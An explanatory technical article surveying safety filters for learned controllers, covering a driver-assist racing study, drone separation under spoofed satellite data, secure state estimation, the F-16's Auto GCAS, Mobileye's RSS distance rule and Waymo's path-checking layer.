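In this study, the learned component was the filter. The researchers trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate the car's future safety margin from 133 measurements, including its speed, the edges of the track and the position of the other car. A second network supplied backup commands. The researchers therefore had no proof that the filter would keep the car safe, and relied on testing it.

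They compared two ways of using the same networks. A "last-resort" filter waited until the estimated margin reached zero, then replaced the driver's steering, throttle and brake commands with the backup's. Their "human-centred" filter required each command to leave at least 70 percent of the current margin, like the discrete-time barrier condition with β = 0.7, and tried to find the command closest to the driver's that met this requirement.

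The filter gave unsatisfactory results when it chose the command closest to the driver's from all those the network rated as safe. It therefore considered only 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the backup's, and took the acceptable one nearest the driver's. A wider search would probably find more commands that the network wrongly rates as safe. Restricting the search compensated for some of the network's errors, but the filter no longer made the smallest possible correction.

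The researchers assigned 29 people to each filter and 25 to a group with no help, keeping the groups similar in experience. Everyone drove five minutes unaided, then ten minutes with the assigned filter or none, then five more unaided. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the ten-minute session, so that expectations would not differ between groups.

Drivers with the human-centred filter almost never left the track or hit the other car. They left the track significantly less often than unaided drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but neither that difference nor the difference in lap times was statistically significant. The human-centred filter did slightly better than the last-resort filter on both types of failure, but these differences were not significant either.

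Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the collision result. Some overtaking drivers went too fast and left the track before they could hit anything, so the unaided group's collision count may be too low. The training also did not treat the other car as an opponent trying to cause a crash, so the filter could not guarantee that drivers would avoid collisions. If the training had done so, the filter would have prevented drivers from racing side by side, and therefore from overtaking, because a hostile driver can always swerve into the car alongside.

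The human-centred filter overrode drivers during 30.3 percent of driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter. Its corrections were smaller on average, and its drivers felt significantly more in control. For these drivers, the size and suddenness of the corrections seem to have mattered more than their number, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how much control a driver loses.

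Unaided drivers felt most in control on average. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of drivers with the human-centred filter, but each group had fewer than thirty people, so the test could have missed a real difference. The finding that the last-resort filter felt unpredictable is weak, because people's answers to the two questions about predictability barely agreed with each other. Oh and colleagues also warn that drivers could come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills, much as a learned controller can come to depend on its filter.

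### Moving from simulation to hardware

Marzari and colleagues also ran their robot on a real indoor course. They used the three best training runs of the controller with the strictest collision limit, which was a harder test of the filter than using weak controllers. Without the filter, the robot reached its goal in 72.7 percent of runs and collided in 24.9 percent. With the filter, it reached the goal in every run without colliding.

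The paper describes these as average results from ten trajectories. Neither percentage for the unfiltered robot corresponds to a whole number of runs out of ten or thirty, so the number of runs is unclear. Ten independent runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent, about the same as the rate without the filter. If each of the three controllers made ten runs, the upper limit falls to about 10 percent. The result is encouraging, but far less certain than the change from 24.9 percent to zero makes it appear.

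A small indoor robot is also one of the few real vehicles that researchers can run without the filter for comparison, because a crash does little damage. With larger vehicles, they usually have to compare filtered runs on hardware with unfiltered runs in simulation, or make no comparison.

Real hardware also imposes deadlines, which can be avoided in simulation by pausing. Zhong and colleagues timed their software on a computer designed for robots. The shield took 14 milliseconds to check a command, but the complete decision, including the learned ranking, typically took 590 milliseconds. A car at 10 m/s would travel 14 cm during the check and almost 6 m during the complete decision. They therefore run the shield on the robot at every step without waiting for the ranking. If the ranking is late, the robot may choose a less useful action, but the shield still checks that action.

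*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) uses a similar separation on a four-legged robot that keeps learning while it walks through a real forest. A safety controller with no learned parts runs 200 times a second on an ordinary processor, while the learning controller runs 20 times a second on a graphics processor, so an overloaded neural network is less likely to delay the safety controller. The robot also records what the safety controller does when it intervenes and trains on those examples, which replaces some of the information that overrides would otherwise hide.

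However, their switching rule, as defined, keeps the learning controller in charge until the robot leaves the set of allowed states. Switching at that point may be acceptable for a speed limit, but it is too late to avoid a tree unless engineers set the boundary well before the tree.

Other hardware trials show that a method can run on a real machine but give less evidence of how much the filter contributes. Cao and colleagues trained their blended controller on a real cart-pole in three runs, sending commands 50 times a second from a small embedded computer. The controller stayed within its limits and relied less on the backup over time. Chiu and colleagues flew six of their drones together, indoors and outdoors, at up to 2 m/s and through gaps 20 cm wide, with no further training after simulation. Those drones had no filter, so the flights are evidence of what training alone can achieve.

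In 2023, machine-learning software also flew the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet, in simulated dogfights against a piloted F-16, while safety pilots aboard the X-62A stood ready to take over. Their presence makes such flights possible, but they may stop a manoeuvre before it becomes dangerous, so a flight without an accident does not show how the software would behave alone.

### Rare events and hazards nobody specified

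The 29 drivers used the human-centred racing filter for a total of 290 minutes. Even if no one had failed in that time, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 per hour at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below one failure per thousand hours would take about 600 times as much driving without a failure, which only filters in everyday service accumulate.

Researchers can make rare events common in a simulator. Oh and colleagues did this in training by starting many practice runs close to a crash. An engineer could likewise put a rowing boat in front of a simulated ferry on every crossing and measure how often the filter avoids it. If the filter failed in 1 percent of these encounters, the accident rate would still depend on how often boats appear in the real harbour. One encounter every hundred hours would mean one accident in ten thousand hours, while one encounter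 an hour would mean one accident in a hundred hours. The simulated boats would also have to behave like real ones, including those whose rowers panic and turn the wrong way.

Hazards that nobody specified are even harder to assess, because the same list often determines what the filter prevents and what the experiment counts. The racing study counted leaving the track and hitting the other car as failures. It used ideal weather with no wind, and the simulator did not model tyre wear. Marzari and colleagues used fixed obstacles in their indoor tests, so those runs provide no evidence about how the robot would respond to a person walking across its path. More runs under the same conditions would reduce uncertainty about the listed failures but would not reveal any others.

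Such an omission can also make a harmful filter look good. In a simulator without passengers, the filter that reverses the ferry's engine during boarding would score well for avoiding the barge. Engineers could find some of these gaps by asking a second team to list hazards and build test cases without seeing the filter's rules, but the tests would still miss hazards that neither team had thought of.

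## Experiments with degraded and falsified sensor data

If a car's distance sensor reads 1 m too long, the car can hit a wall even with a safety filter, because the filter and the learned controller use the same reading. A fault produces such errors regardless of what the car is doing, but an attacker can choose the error and will often choose one that makes a dangerous state look safe. The learned controller then keeps the car at the same speed, and the filter allows the command.

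Small delivery drones are especially exposed to this problem because each one works out its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it to its neighbours, and no radar checks the broadcasts. Reflections from buildings can shift a measured position by 10 to 60 m, according to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026). If bad signals affect a whole neighbourhood, a drone has the wrong position for itself and for every drone around it. Because these errors have a common cause, comparing broadcasts may not reveal them.

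### Correcting the command or the observation

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways of protecting a learned controller from such errors. The experiments used BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, with about 65 drones per episode on fixed routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone's controller chooses to slow down by about 2.6 m/s, hold its speed or speed up by the same amount, but it cannot leave the route. Two drones that pass within 100 m of each other count as a near mid-air collision. Zongo and Wei trained the controller on accurate data, and with accurate data it had 0.02 near mid-air collisions per episode.

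They then added errors of different strengths. At full strength, an error can shift a drone's position by up to 60 m along each map axis and its speed by up to 2 m/s. The simulated adversary always uses the error to hide danger, so drones seem farther apart and closing more slowly than they are.

Both protections start from an assumed limit on the error and compute the most dangerous traffic picture that fits the received data. If the assumed limit is 70 percent of full strength, each drone's position could be off by 42 m toward the other, so two drones that appear 180 m apart along one map axis may be only 96 m apart.

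Action filtering uses this worst-case picture to check the controller's command. For two drones d metres apart and closing at c metres per second, the safety margin is

h = d² − 100² − αdc

where α, in seconds, sets how much the closing speed counts. For drones closing at 12 m/s, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 106 m if α is 1, at 134 m if α is 5 and at 276 m if α is 20. The filter predicts the margin one second ahead for each of the three commands. It allows those that meet a discrete-time barrier condition, which lets a positive margin shrink by at most 20 percent per step, and picks the allowed command closest to the controller's choice.

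Observation filtering gives the controller the worst-case picture instead of the received data, then applies the controller's command without checking it. It is therefore not a safety filter in the strict sense, and the learned controller keeps full control authority.

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting. The table gives near-collisions per episode when observation filtering assumes a limit of 70 percent.

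| Actual error strength | No protection | Observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 35% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the error strengths, observation filtering cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode and raised the average minimum separation from 250 m to 375 m. With action filtering, the near-collision rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no protection, whatever limit the filter assumed.

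With good signals, observation filtering raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08. Zongo and Wei attribute this to false alarms, which make the controller react to dangers that do not exist. In 100 episodes, these rates amount to about two and eight near-collisions. If the events were independent and the true rates equal, ten near-collisions would split at least this unevenly about 11 percent of the time. The increase is therefore uncertain, but assuming a limit of 100 percent also raised the rate with good signals, which is consistent with their explanation.

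If the increase is real, whether observation filtering reduces near-collisions overall depends on how often signals are bad. Filtering adds 0.06 near-collisions per episode when signals are good and prevents 0.17 when they are bad at 25 percent error strength, so at that strength it would reduce the total only if signals were bad in more than about a quarter of episodes. At full strength it prevents 0.59, which lowers the threshold to about one episode in eleven.

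These figures probably overstate the benefit for ordinary reflections from buildings. The simulated adversary always makes drones look farther apart, and observation filtering always makes them look closer together, so the filtering partly subtracts the error the adversary added. Reflections can also make drones look too close, and filtering then increases the error.

The assumed error limit also has to suit the environment. With a limit of only 10 percent, near-collision rates stayed high once the actual error reached 25 percent. Zongo and Wei suggest limits of 70 to 100 percent for streets between tall buildings and 40 to 50 percent for suburbs.

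### Why filtering the actions did not help

Both methods used the same worst-case picture, so poor information cannot explain the difference between them. Zongo and Wei attribute it to the barrier condition's short horizon, which covers only one second, while the controller has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds. For example, a drone might speed up to clear a crossing before another drone arrives. Its first command brings the two closer together, so a one-second check may reject it. If the filter then slows the drone, both may reach the crossing at the same time.

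The results for different values of α support this account. Action filtering had moderate near-collision rates when α was 1 second. The rates approached those of the unprotected controller at 10 seconds and were at least as high at 20 seconds. A larger α makes the filter intervene earlier, including in encounters that the controller would have resolved by itself. Observation filtering performed about equally well with every value.

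However, disruption cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter changed relatively few commands when the assumed limit was 70 percent or less. Most of the controller's commands already met the barrier condition at those limits, and near-collisions still happened. The override rate approached 100 percent only when the limit was 100 percent and the actual errors were small, and safety did not improve in that case either.

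Several features of the experiment limit how far the result applies to other filters:

- **The barrier.** Zongo and Wei designed it by hand from distance and closing speed. A barrier that took account of the next ten seconds might have allowed the drone to speed up through the crossing.
- **The commands.** With only three choices, the filter could not make a small correction, and it could not turn the drone.
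- **The training.** The controller had never flown with the filter, so it could not learn manoeuvres that the filter would allow.
- **The headings.** The simulation assumed that every drone's heading was correct. Zongo and Wei warn that false headings could defeat observation filtering by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

They also compared the two methods only with an unprotected controller, not with a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which accounts for all future time.

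Observation filtering depends on a controller that already responds well to danger. If the controller had never learned to slow down for close traffic, making traffic appear closer would not help. The controller also has to respond sensibly to observations that may not have appeared in its training.

Engineers can instead train the controller on false data. Zongo and colleagues did this by shifting every reading by its maximum error, in whichever direction lowered a neural network's estimate of future reward. The false reading is s − κ × sign(∇V), where s is the true state, κ is the list of maximum errors and V is the network's estimate. This formula requires much less computation than searching for the worst error at every training step. In simulation, the trained controller had almost no collisions when up to 35 percent of observations were false. Zongo and Wei expect this training to complement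 observation filtering but have not tested the combination.

### The guarantee that only action filtering can offer

Zongo and Wei concede that action filtering can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the learned controller does. Observation filtering is supported only by tests of one controller. A regulator who required a proof could therefore prefer action filtering despite its poor results in these experiments.

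That guarantee would not have applied to the filter in this experiment. If the guarantee's conditions had held, drones that started safely apart would have had no near-collisions. The filter predicted the next distance as if the other drone kept its speed, but every drone could change speed each second. It also checked the barrier condition only at the state with the smallest margin, whereas *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) requires the condition to hold for every state that the measurements allow.

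### Filters that plan for every possible state

An action filter with a longer horizon can protect a vehicle against false data, at least in simulation. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, built one for vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images or other measurements. At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. It takes the received image and an assumed limit on how much an attacker could have changed each pixel.
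2. A network verification tool calculates bounds on what the neural network could have output for the true image.
3. The filter widens these bounds by the network's own maximum error, which gives a box containing the vehicle's true state.
4. It passes the controller's command only if, from every state in the box and under every permitted disturbance, the next state would have a Hamilton-Jacobi value of zero or more. Otherwise, it applies the command with the best worst-case value.

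Rober and colleagues tested a safety filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway 20 m wide. When the images were falsified and there was no filter, the aircraft left the runway. With the filter, it stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the same images. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds.

For about 3 m of the taxi run, the box of possible states extended beyond the safe set, so the filter could not find a command that was safe from every state in the box. It commanded the hardest possible right turn, which improved safety for every possible position near the left edge. The proof depends on there being one direction that improves safety from every state in the box. If the box covered positions near both edges, turning right would help near the left edge but cause an accident near the right edge.

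In another test, a vehicle moved around a small area while an attacker falsified its measured distances to four landmarks. An ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter let the vehicle leave the area on some runs, while GUARDIAN kept it inside on every run. Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier filters designed for measurement errors. When the errors were large, no command satisfied the measurement-robust barrier's condition, but GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. This comparison used a simulated system with only one state variable, and the barrier filters were not designed for attacks.

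These results show that not every action filter fails the way the one in the drone experiment did. They do not test the claim that overriding commands disrupts learned manoeuvres, because the taxiing aircraft's controller was a simple steering formula with no learned manoeuvres. The method also has the usual limits of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and its proof covers only vehicles with a single command, or vehicles that engineers can split into single-command parts.

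### When an error bound is too small

Engineers may derive a filter's error bound from normal operation, without sensor attacks. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, studied what happens to such a bound during an attack. Their system combines a safety filter with a state estimator and an alarm that sounds if sensor readings differ too much from the estimator's predictions.

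In the main example, the estimation error could reach 1.22 units in normal operation and 19.37 units under an attack that did not trigger the alarm. A filter that allowed for an error of only 1.22 stayed inactive while the simulated system left its safe set, because false readings made the state look safe. Allowing for 19.37 kept the system safe but forced it to stay much farther from the edge of that set. The attacker could replace every reading and knew how the system worked, so less capable attackers might do less damage.

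A more sensitive alarm would limit the error but could sound when nothing was wrong. Stafström and colleagues prove that if an alarm has no false positives, the calculated bound under attack is at least as large as the normal bound, and they find that it is usually larger. Accepting a few false alarms may be reasonable, because in many of the 1,000 random systems they simulated, lowering the alarm threshold by a quarter hardly increased the false alarm rate.

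Engineers can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors and more on its model of the vehicle. This reduces the error an attacker can cause but usually increases the error in normal operation. For a system that is unstable without feedback, such as a rod balanced on a motor, the error under attack can grow without limit, so no fixed margin is enough. Such a system needs a local controller that keeps it stable using measurements the attacker cannot change.

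### Working out which sensors to trust

Secure state estimation uses redundant sensors to narrow down the vehicle's true state when some sensors give false readings. The designers assume a maximum number of false sensors, but not which ones they are. If a vehicle has five sensors and at most two are false, at least three are correct. For every group of three, the estimator checks whether any motion of the vehicle is consistent with both the group's recent readings and the commands sent to the vehicle. It discards the groups for which no such motion exists. The remaining groups give a list of plausible states, one of which is the true state.

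The safety filter then looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state. If one state puts a drone near the left edge of its permitted area and another near the right edge, the command must be safe in both places.

How much this guarantees depends on the amount of redundancy. Let s be the largest number of false sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, prove two results for a vehicle with an exact model and a valid barrier:

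- If engineers could remove any s sensors and still determine the state from the rest, the list of plausible states is finite. The vehicle stays safe as long as the filter always finds an allowed command.
- If they could remove any 2s sensors and still determine the state, only the true state remains plausible. An allowed command then always exists.

The second result generalizes the car example, in which the car needs three distance sensors to cope with one false reading. Readings from different kinds of sensor can also be checked against each other. For example, the measured speed limits how quickly a position reading should change.

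Tan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle with five sensors, two of which gave false data. A remote controller used only those two, so its data showed the vehicle following the intended path while the real vehicle left its permitted strip. With the secure filter, the vehicle stayed inside the strip. Any three sensors could determine the vehicle's state, except when it stood still or moved exactly along one map axis. A single sensor was not always enough, so the guarantee still depended on the filter finding an allowed command.

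In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a quadrotor around a square course inside a 6 m by 6 m boundary. They falsified one of its eight position and speed readings in four ways: freezing it, adding noise, scaling it or shifting it by a constant. With an ordinary barrier filter, the drone crossed the boundary in two of the four cases in simulation and three in flight. After the secure filter took over, the drone returned to the permitted area and stayed there.

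In the flight tests, the redundant readings were exact copies of a single estimate, and the researchers altered one copy in software. Independent sensors would also disagree because of noise, which would make a small false shift harder to detect. When the filter found no allowed command, it sent a stop command, which a fixed-wing aircraft could not follow.

Redundancy helps only if an attacker cannot falsify too many sensors at once. Two satellite receivers on the same drone, for example, may both accept the same false signal. The drone then needs a different source of information, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, and its software must use that source properly. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) found that false data from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could alone make a deployed vehicle perform an emergency stop or abandon its mission, even though the vehicle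 also had cameras.

### Interventions that an attacker might want

An attacker can cause harm without defeating a filter by triggering its normal response. A false obstacle can stop a delivery vehicle in a tunnel or a ferry in front of a container ship, and the filter may follow its rules correctly in both cases. Weak filter designs can allow worse outcomes than a stop. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports that attackers can exploit flaws in existing safety filter algorithms to cause collisions involving humanoid robots.

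Measures that prevent an attacker from stopping a safety filter from intervening can make false interventions easier to cause. For example, if the car always uses the shorter of two distance readings, an attacker who makes one sensor read too short can stop the car at any time. Using the middle of three readings prevents this, as long as only one is false.

Secure filters have a similar weakness when several states remain plausible. In the flight test with a constant shift, the quadrotor stayed inside its boundary but kept farther from one side than necessary. A false state near the opposite side could leave no allowed command, and the quadrotor would then hover until its battery ran out.

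Operators could turn on observation filtering only when they detect bad satellite signals, which would avoid its false alarms in normal conditions. But an attacker who triggered the detector would switch the drones to worst-case data while their signals were still good. If the increase from 0.02 to 0.08 is real, this alone would quadruple the near-collision rate.

Several protective systems on one vehicle can also interfere with each other. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a driver assistance system's perception. Timely interventions by drivers and automatic safety systems helped prevent accidents, but the researchers found that designers also need to resolve conflicts between these interventions.

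Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A ferry could slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and stop only when an independent sensor confirms it. If the obstacle is real and only one sensor can detect it, the ferry keeps approaching while it waits for confirmation. At 5 m/s, it travels up to 10 m during a two-second wait, so it must start checking at least that much earlier.

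## Safety filters in service on aircraft and road vehicles

The US Air Force has flown a safety filter on its F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the way is clear. Its designers had to solve false alarms before pilots would accept it. Waymo's robotaxis carry a filter that supervises a learned driver instead of a human one, but the company has published much less about how well that filter works.

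### How Auto GCAS takes control

Auto GCAS resembles the filter that simulates full braking before it lets a car accelerate. It continually predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a terrain profile drawn from onboard elevation data. If the path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft will clear the terrain, according to Thuloweit in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

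The F-16 version uses only this manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training. Hobbs and colleagues say this familiarity improved pilots' opinion of the system. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft evaluate three or more manoeuvres, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the nose is pitched too far above the direction of flight, and when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or start one manually. To avoid interfering, the system stays inactive during landing, and the pilot can switch it off or choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

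Preventing collisions ranks last because pilots would not keep using a system that annoyed them. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing of each recovery and their own anxiety. The researchers measured how much time was left when each recovery began, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time left is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

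### The May 2016 rescue and later saves

On 5 May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots over Arizona. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and the cockpit's voice warning to pull up sounded at about 8,000. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

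The student later said that he woke to his instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and began to pull up. Thuloweit reports that the automatic recovery had already started by then.

Warnings alone are a poor defence against this kind of accident. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At more than 900 feet per second, the F-16 would have fallen over 24,000 feet in that time, more height than it had. This student woke sooner than average, so he might have recovered on his own. But he would have lost about 900 feet with each further second of delay, and even the automatic recovery left him less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

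*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL helped develop the system. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. The Aviationist cites a higher Air Force figure from 2022 of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

These counts are fairly direct evidence of what the filter contributes. Auto GCAS is required to record every activation, so investigators can work out where the aircraft was heading. Because the system waits until an alert pilot would have acted, probably few of the pilots it saved were about to pull up anyway. However, the counts leave out false recoveries and the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

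AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 accidents in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. But this figure predates the system's service record. Cragg (2009), in *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes*, attributed it to a NASA test director five years before the first F-16 squadrons had the system.

Air Combat Command says the laboratory's flight-test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the true failure rate in similar conditions was probably below about 1 in 560. However, the test pilots flew towards the ground on purpose, and an unconscious pilot may put the aircraft into an attitude the tests did not cover.

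The US Navy has so far given similar technology only an advisory role on its Super Hornet fighters. Their terrain warning system alerts the pilot and shows how to avoid the ground, but the pilot must carry out the maneuver. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy said that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal accidents in this family of aircraft over the past two decades. It will begin installing Auto GCAS on these aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026). The Marine Corps pushed for a similar system on its older Hornets after crashes between 2010 and 2016, according to Naval Aviation News (2026).

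### Replacing the pilot with a learned controller

Auto GCAS would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft, but its service record would be a poor guide to how well it would prevent crashes.

Pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake. Auto GCAS was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and it has made about a dozen saves since 2014. If it does stop 98 percent of these accidents, it would miss about 0.2 crashes for every 11 it prevents. A network that got into such dives a hundred times as often would have 1,100 saves and about 22 crashes with the same filter. The network might also get into dives that pilots never fly, for which the tests provide no evidence.

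Several of the requirements also assume a competent pilot. For example, Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing, which is when a network that misjudged its height would most need protection. An uncrewed aircraft would need a second filter for landing.

Engineers can't give the network the pilot's power to interrupt a recovery, because the network could then cancel any correction and the filter would be only advisory. They could let a verified program or a remote operator cancel false recoveries instead, but that program or person would need a reliable way to recognise them.

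If a network flew the aircraft instead of a pilot, engineers might be able to start recoveries earlier and use larger buffers, because no pilot would lose patience and switch the system off. They would still have to limit both for aircraft whose missions require low flight, but they could no longer use pilots' comfort to set the limits.

The Air Force is flying F-16s with AI at the controls, supervised for now by a person. Six modified aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base carry autonomy software on top of their unchanged core avionics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), which summarizes a Stars and Stripes report. A pilot commands the take-off and can override the software. This arrangement keeps certification short while the Air Force collects flight data.

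### A distance rule for moving traffic

An F-16's filter deals with terrain that is fixed and mapped, but a car's filter has to allow for other vehicles, whose drivers may brake at any moment. The Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

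The rule for following another car assumes a bad sequence of events. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for a short response time, then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The smallest safe distance between them is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ (rho) is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can rely on, and B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

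Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car may brake at 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/10, or 44.1 m, to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 m.

The rear car must therefore stay at least 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m behind. If the front car were a wall and the response time were zero, the formula would reduce to v²/10, the stopping distance in the earlier example.

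A filter can evaluate this formula almost instantly for any path a learned planner proposes. If the distance is too short, the rule requires the rear car to brake. Engineers can prove that a car obeying the rule will not hit the car in front, as long as both cars stay within the assumed limits and the measured distance and speeds are correct.

Engineers choose the braking values. If they assumed that the front car could brake only as hard as the rear one, at 5 m/s², the required distance would fall to 14.35 m. The car would fit more easily into dense traffic but could hit a sports car that stopped abruptly. With the larger distance, other drivers would often move into the gap, and the car would have to fall back each time. Auto GCAS's designers faced the same choice between protection and nuisance, but they could ask the pilots, whereas the choice for a car also affects everyone else on the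 road.

"Responsibility" in the name refers to who is to blame when somebody breaks the rules. If another driver cuts in 5 m ahead at a lower speed, the car behind must brake but may be unable to avoid a collision. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is then to blame. RSS guarantees that the automated car will not cause an accident of the specified kinds, which is weaker than guaranteeing that no one will be hurt.

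### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses a learned model to plan its cars' paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a separate onboard layer that verifies these paths. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop" and overrides the model.

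Waymo's path-checking layer looks like the Simplex architecture, but Waymo describes the checker itself as AI-based and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned checker may be very good, but it is not easy to verify, as a safety filter should be, unless its final tests are conventional code that engineers have verified separately. Waymo has not published such a verification, nor does it explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path or how often this happens.

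The checker's independence matters just as much. Waymo builds its onboard software from a large foundation model. One part of this model combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other features. Another part uses these to predict what other road users will do, generate paths for the car, and produce the signals for checking those paths. The smaller model in the car has a similar structure.

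If the driver plans a path through a cyclist whom the model has detected, the checker can reject it. If the model has missed the cyclist, a checker that relies on the same list of objects will accept the path. If one in ten of the driver's dangerous paths comes from missed objects, even a perfect check of the other nine could cut accidents by at most a factor of ten. Using three kinds of sensor makes a missed cyclist less likely, but it doesn't give the checker an independent set of detections if a single model combines all three.

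A manoeuvre can also be dangerous without breaking a physical limit or traffic law. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it, where a path past the fire would satisfy a simple collision check. For such cases, Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which can suggest that the car turn around or take another route. The company says such models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness by themselves, so in its design they offer hints while faster components drive the car.

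Waymo uses an offline system called the Critic to find poor driving in recordings and simulations. Waymo says that without a discerning Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver, the Critic and the simulator all come from the same foundation model. If that model consistently misinterprets a crossing guard's signals, for example, the Critic may not flag the driver's mistake and the simulator may not reproduce the situation properly.

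### The argument over end-to-end learning

In a pure end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Some of Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on such systems, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes the hope that, with more data and smarter models, a newer company could put cars on the road sooner. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that these competitors' approach introduces risks because even the best models still "hallucinate".

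Waymo accepts much of their reasoning. It used to have separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and says this became impossible to maintain at scale. A few large models can learn from data what matters, instead of relying on "brittle human priors". The company also trains its whole system together, so that errors in the final path can be used to improve the earlier perception stages. Unlike the pure approach, its system keeps an explicit description of objects and roads between perception and driving, which a checker can use.

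A pure end-to-end network provides no such description. To add a filter, engineers would have to build separate perception software that could find the cyclist without the network. This would cost more and use more of the car's computing power, but the filter could then catch some of the objects that the network missed, which a filter sharing the driving system's perception could not. A developer willing to pay for this might therefore end up with a more independent filter than Waymo's.

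### When a whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

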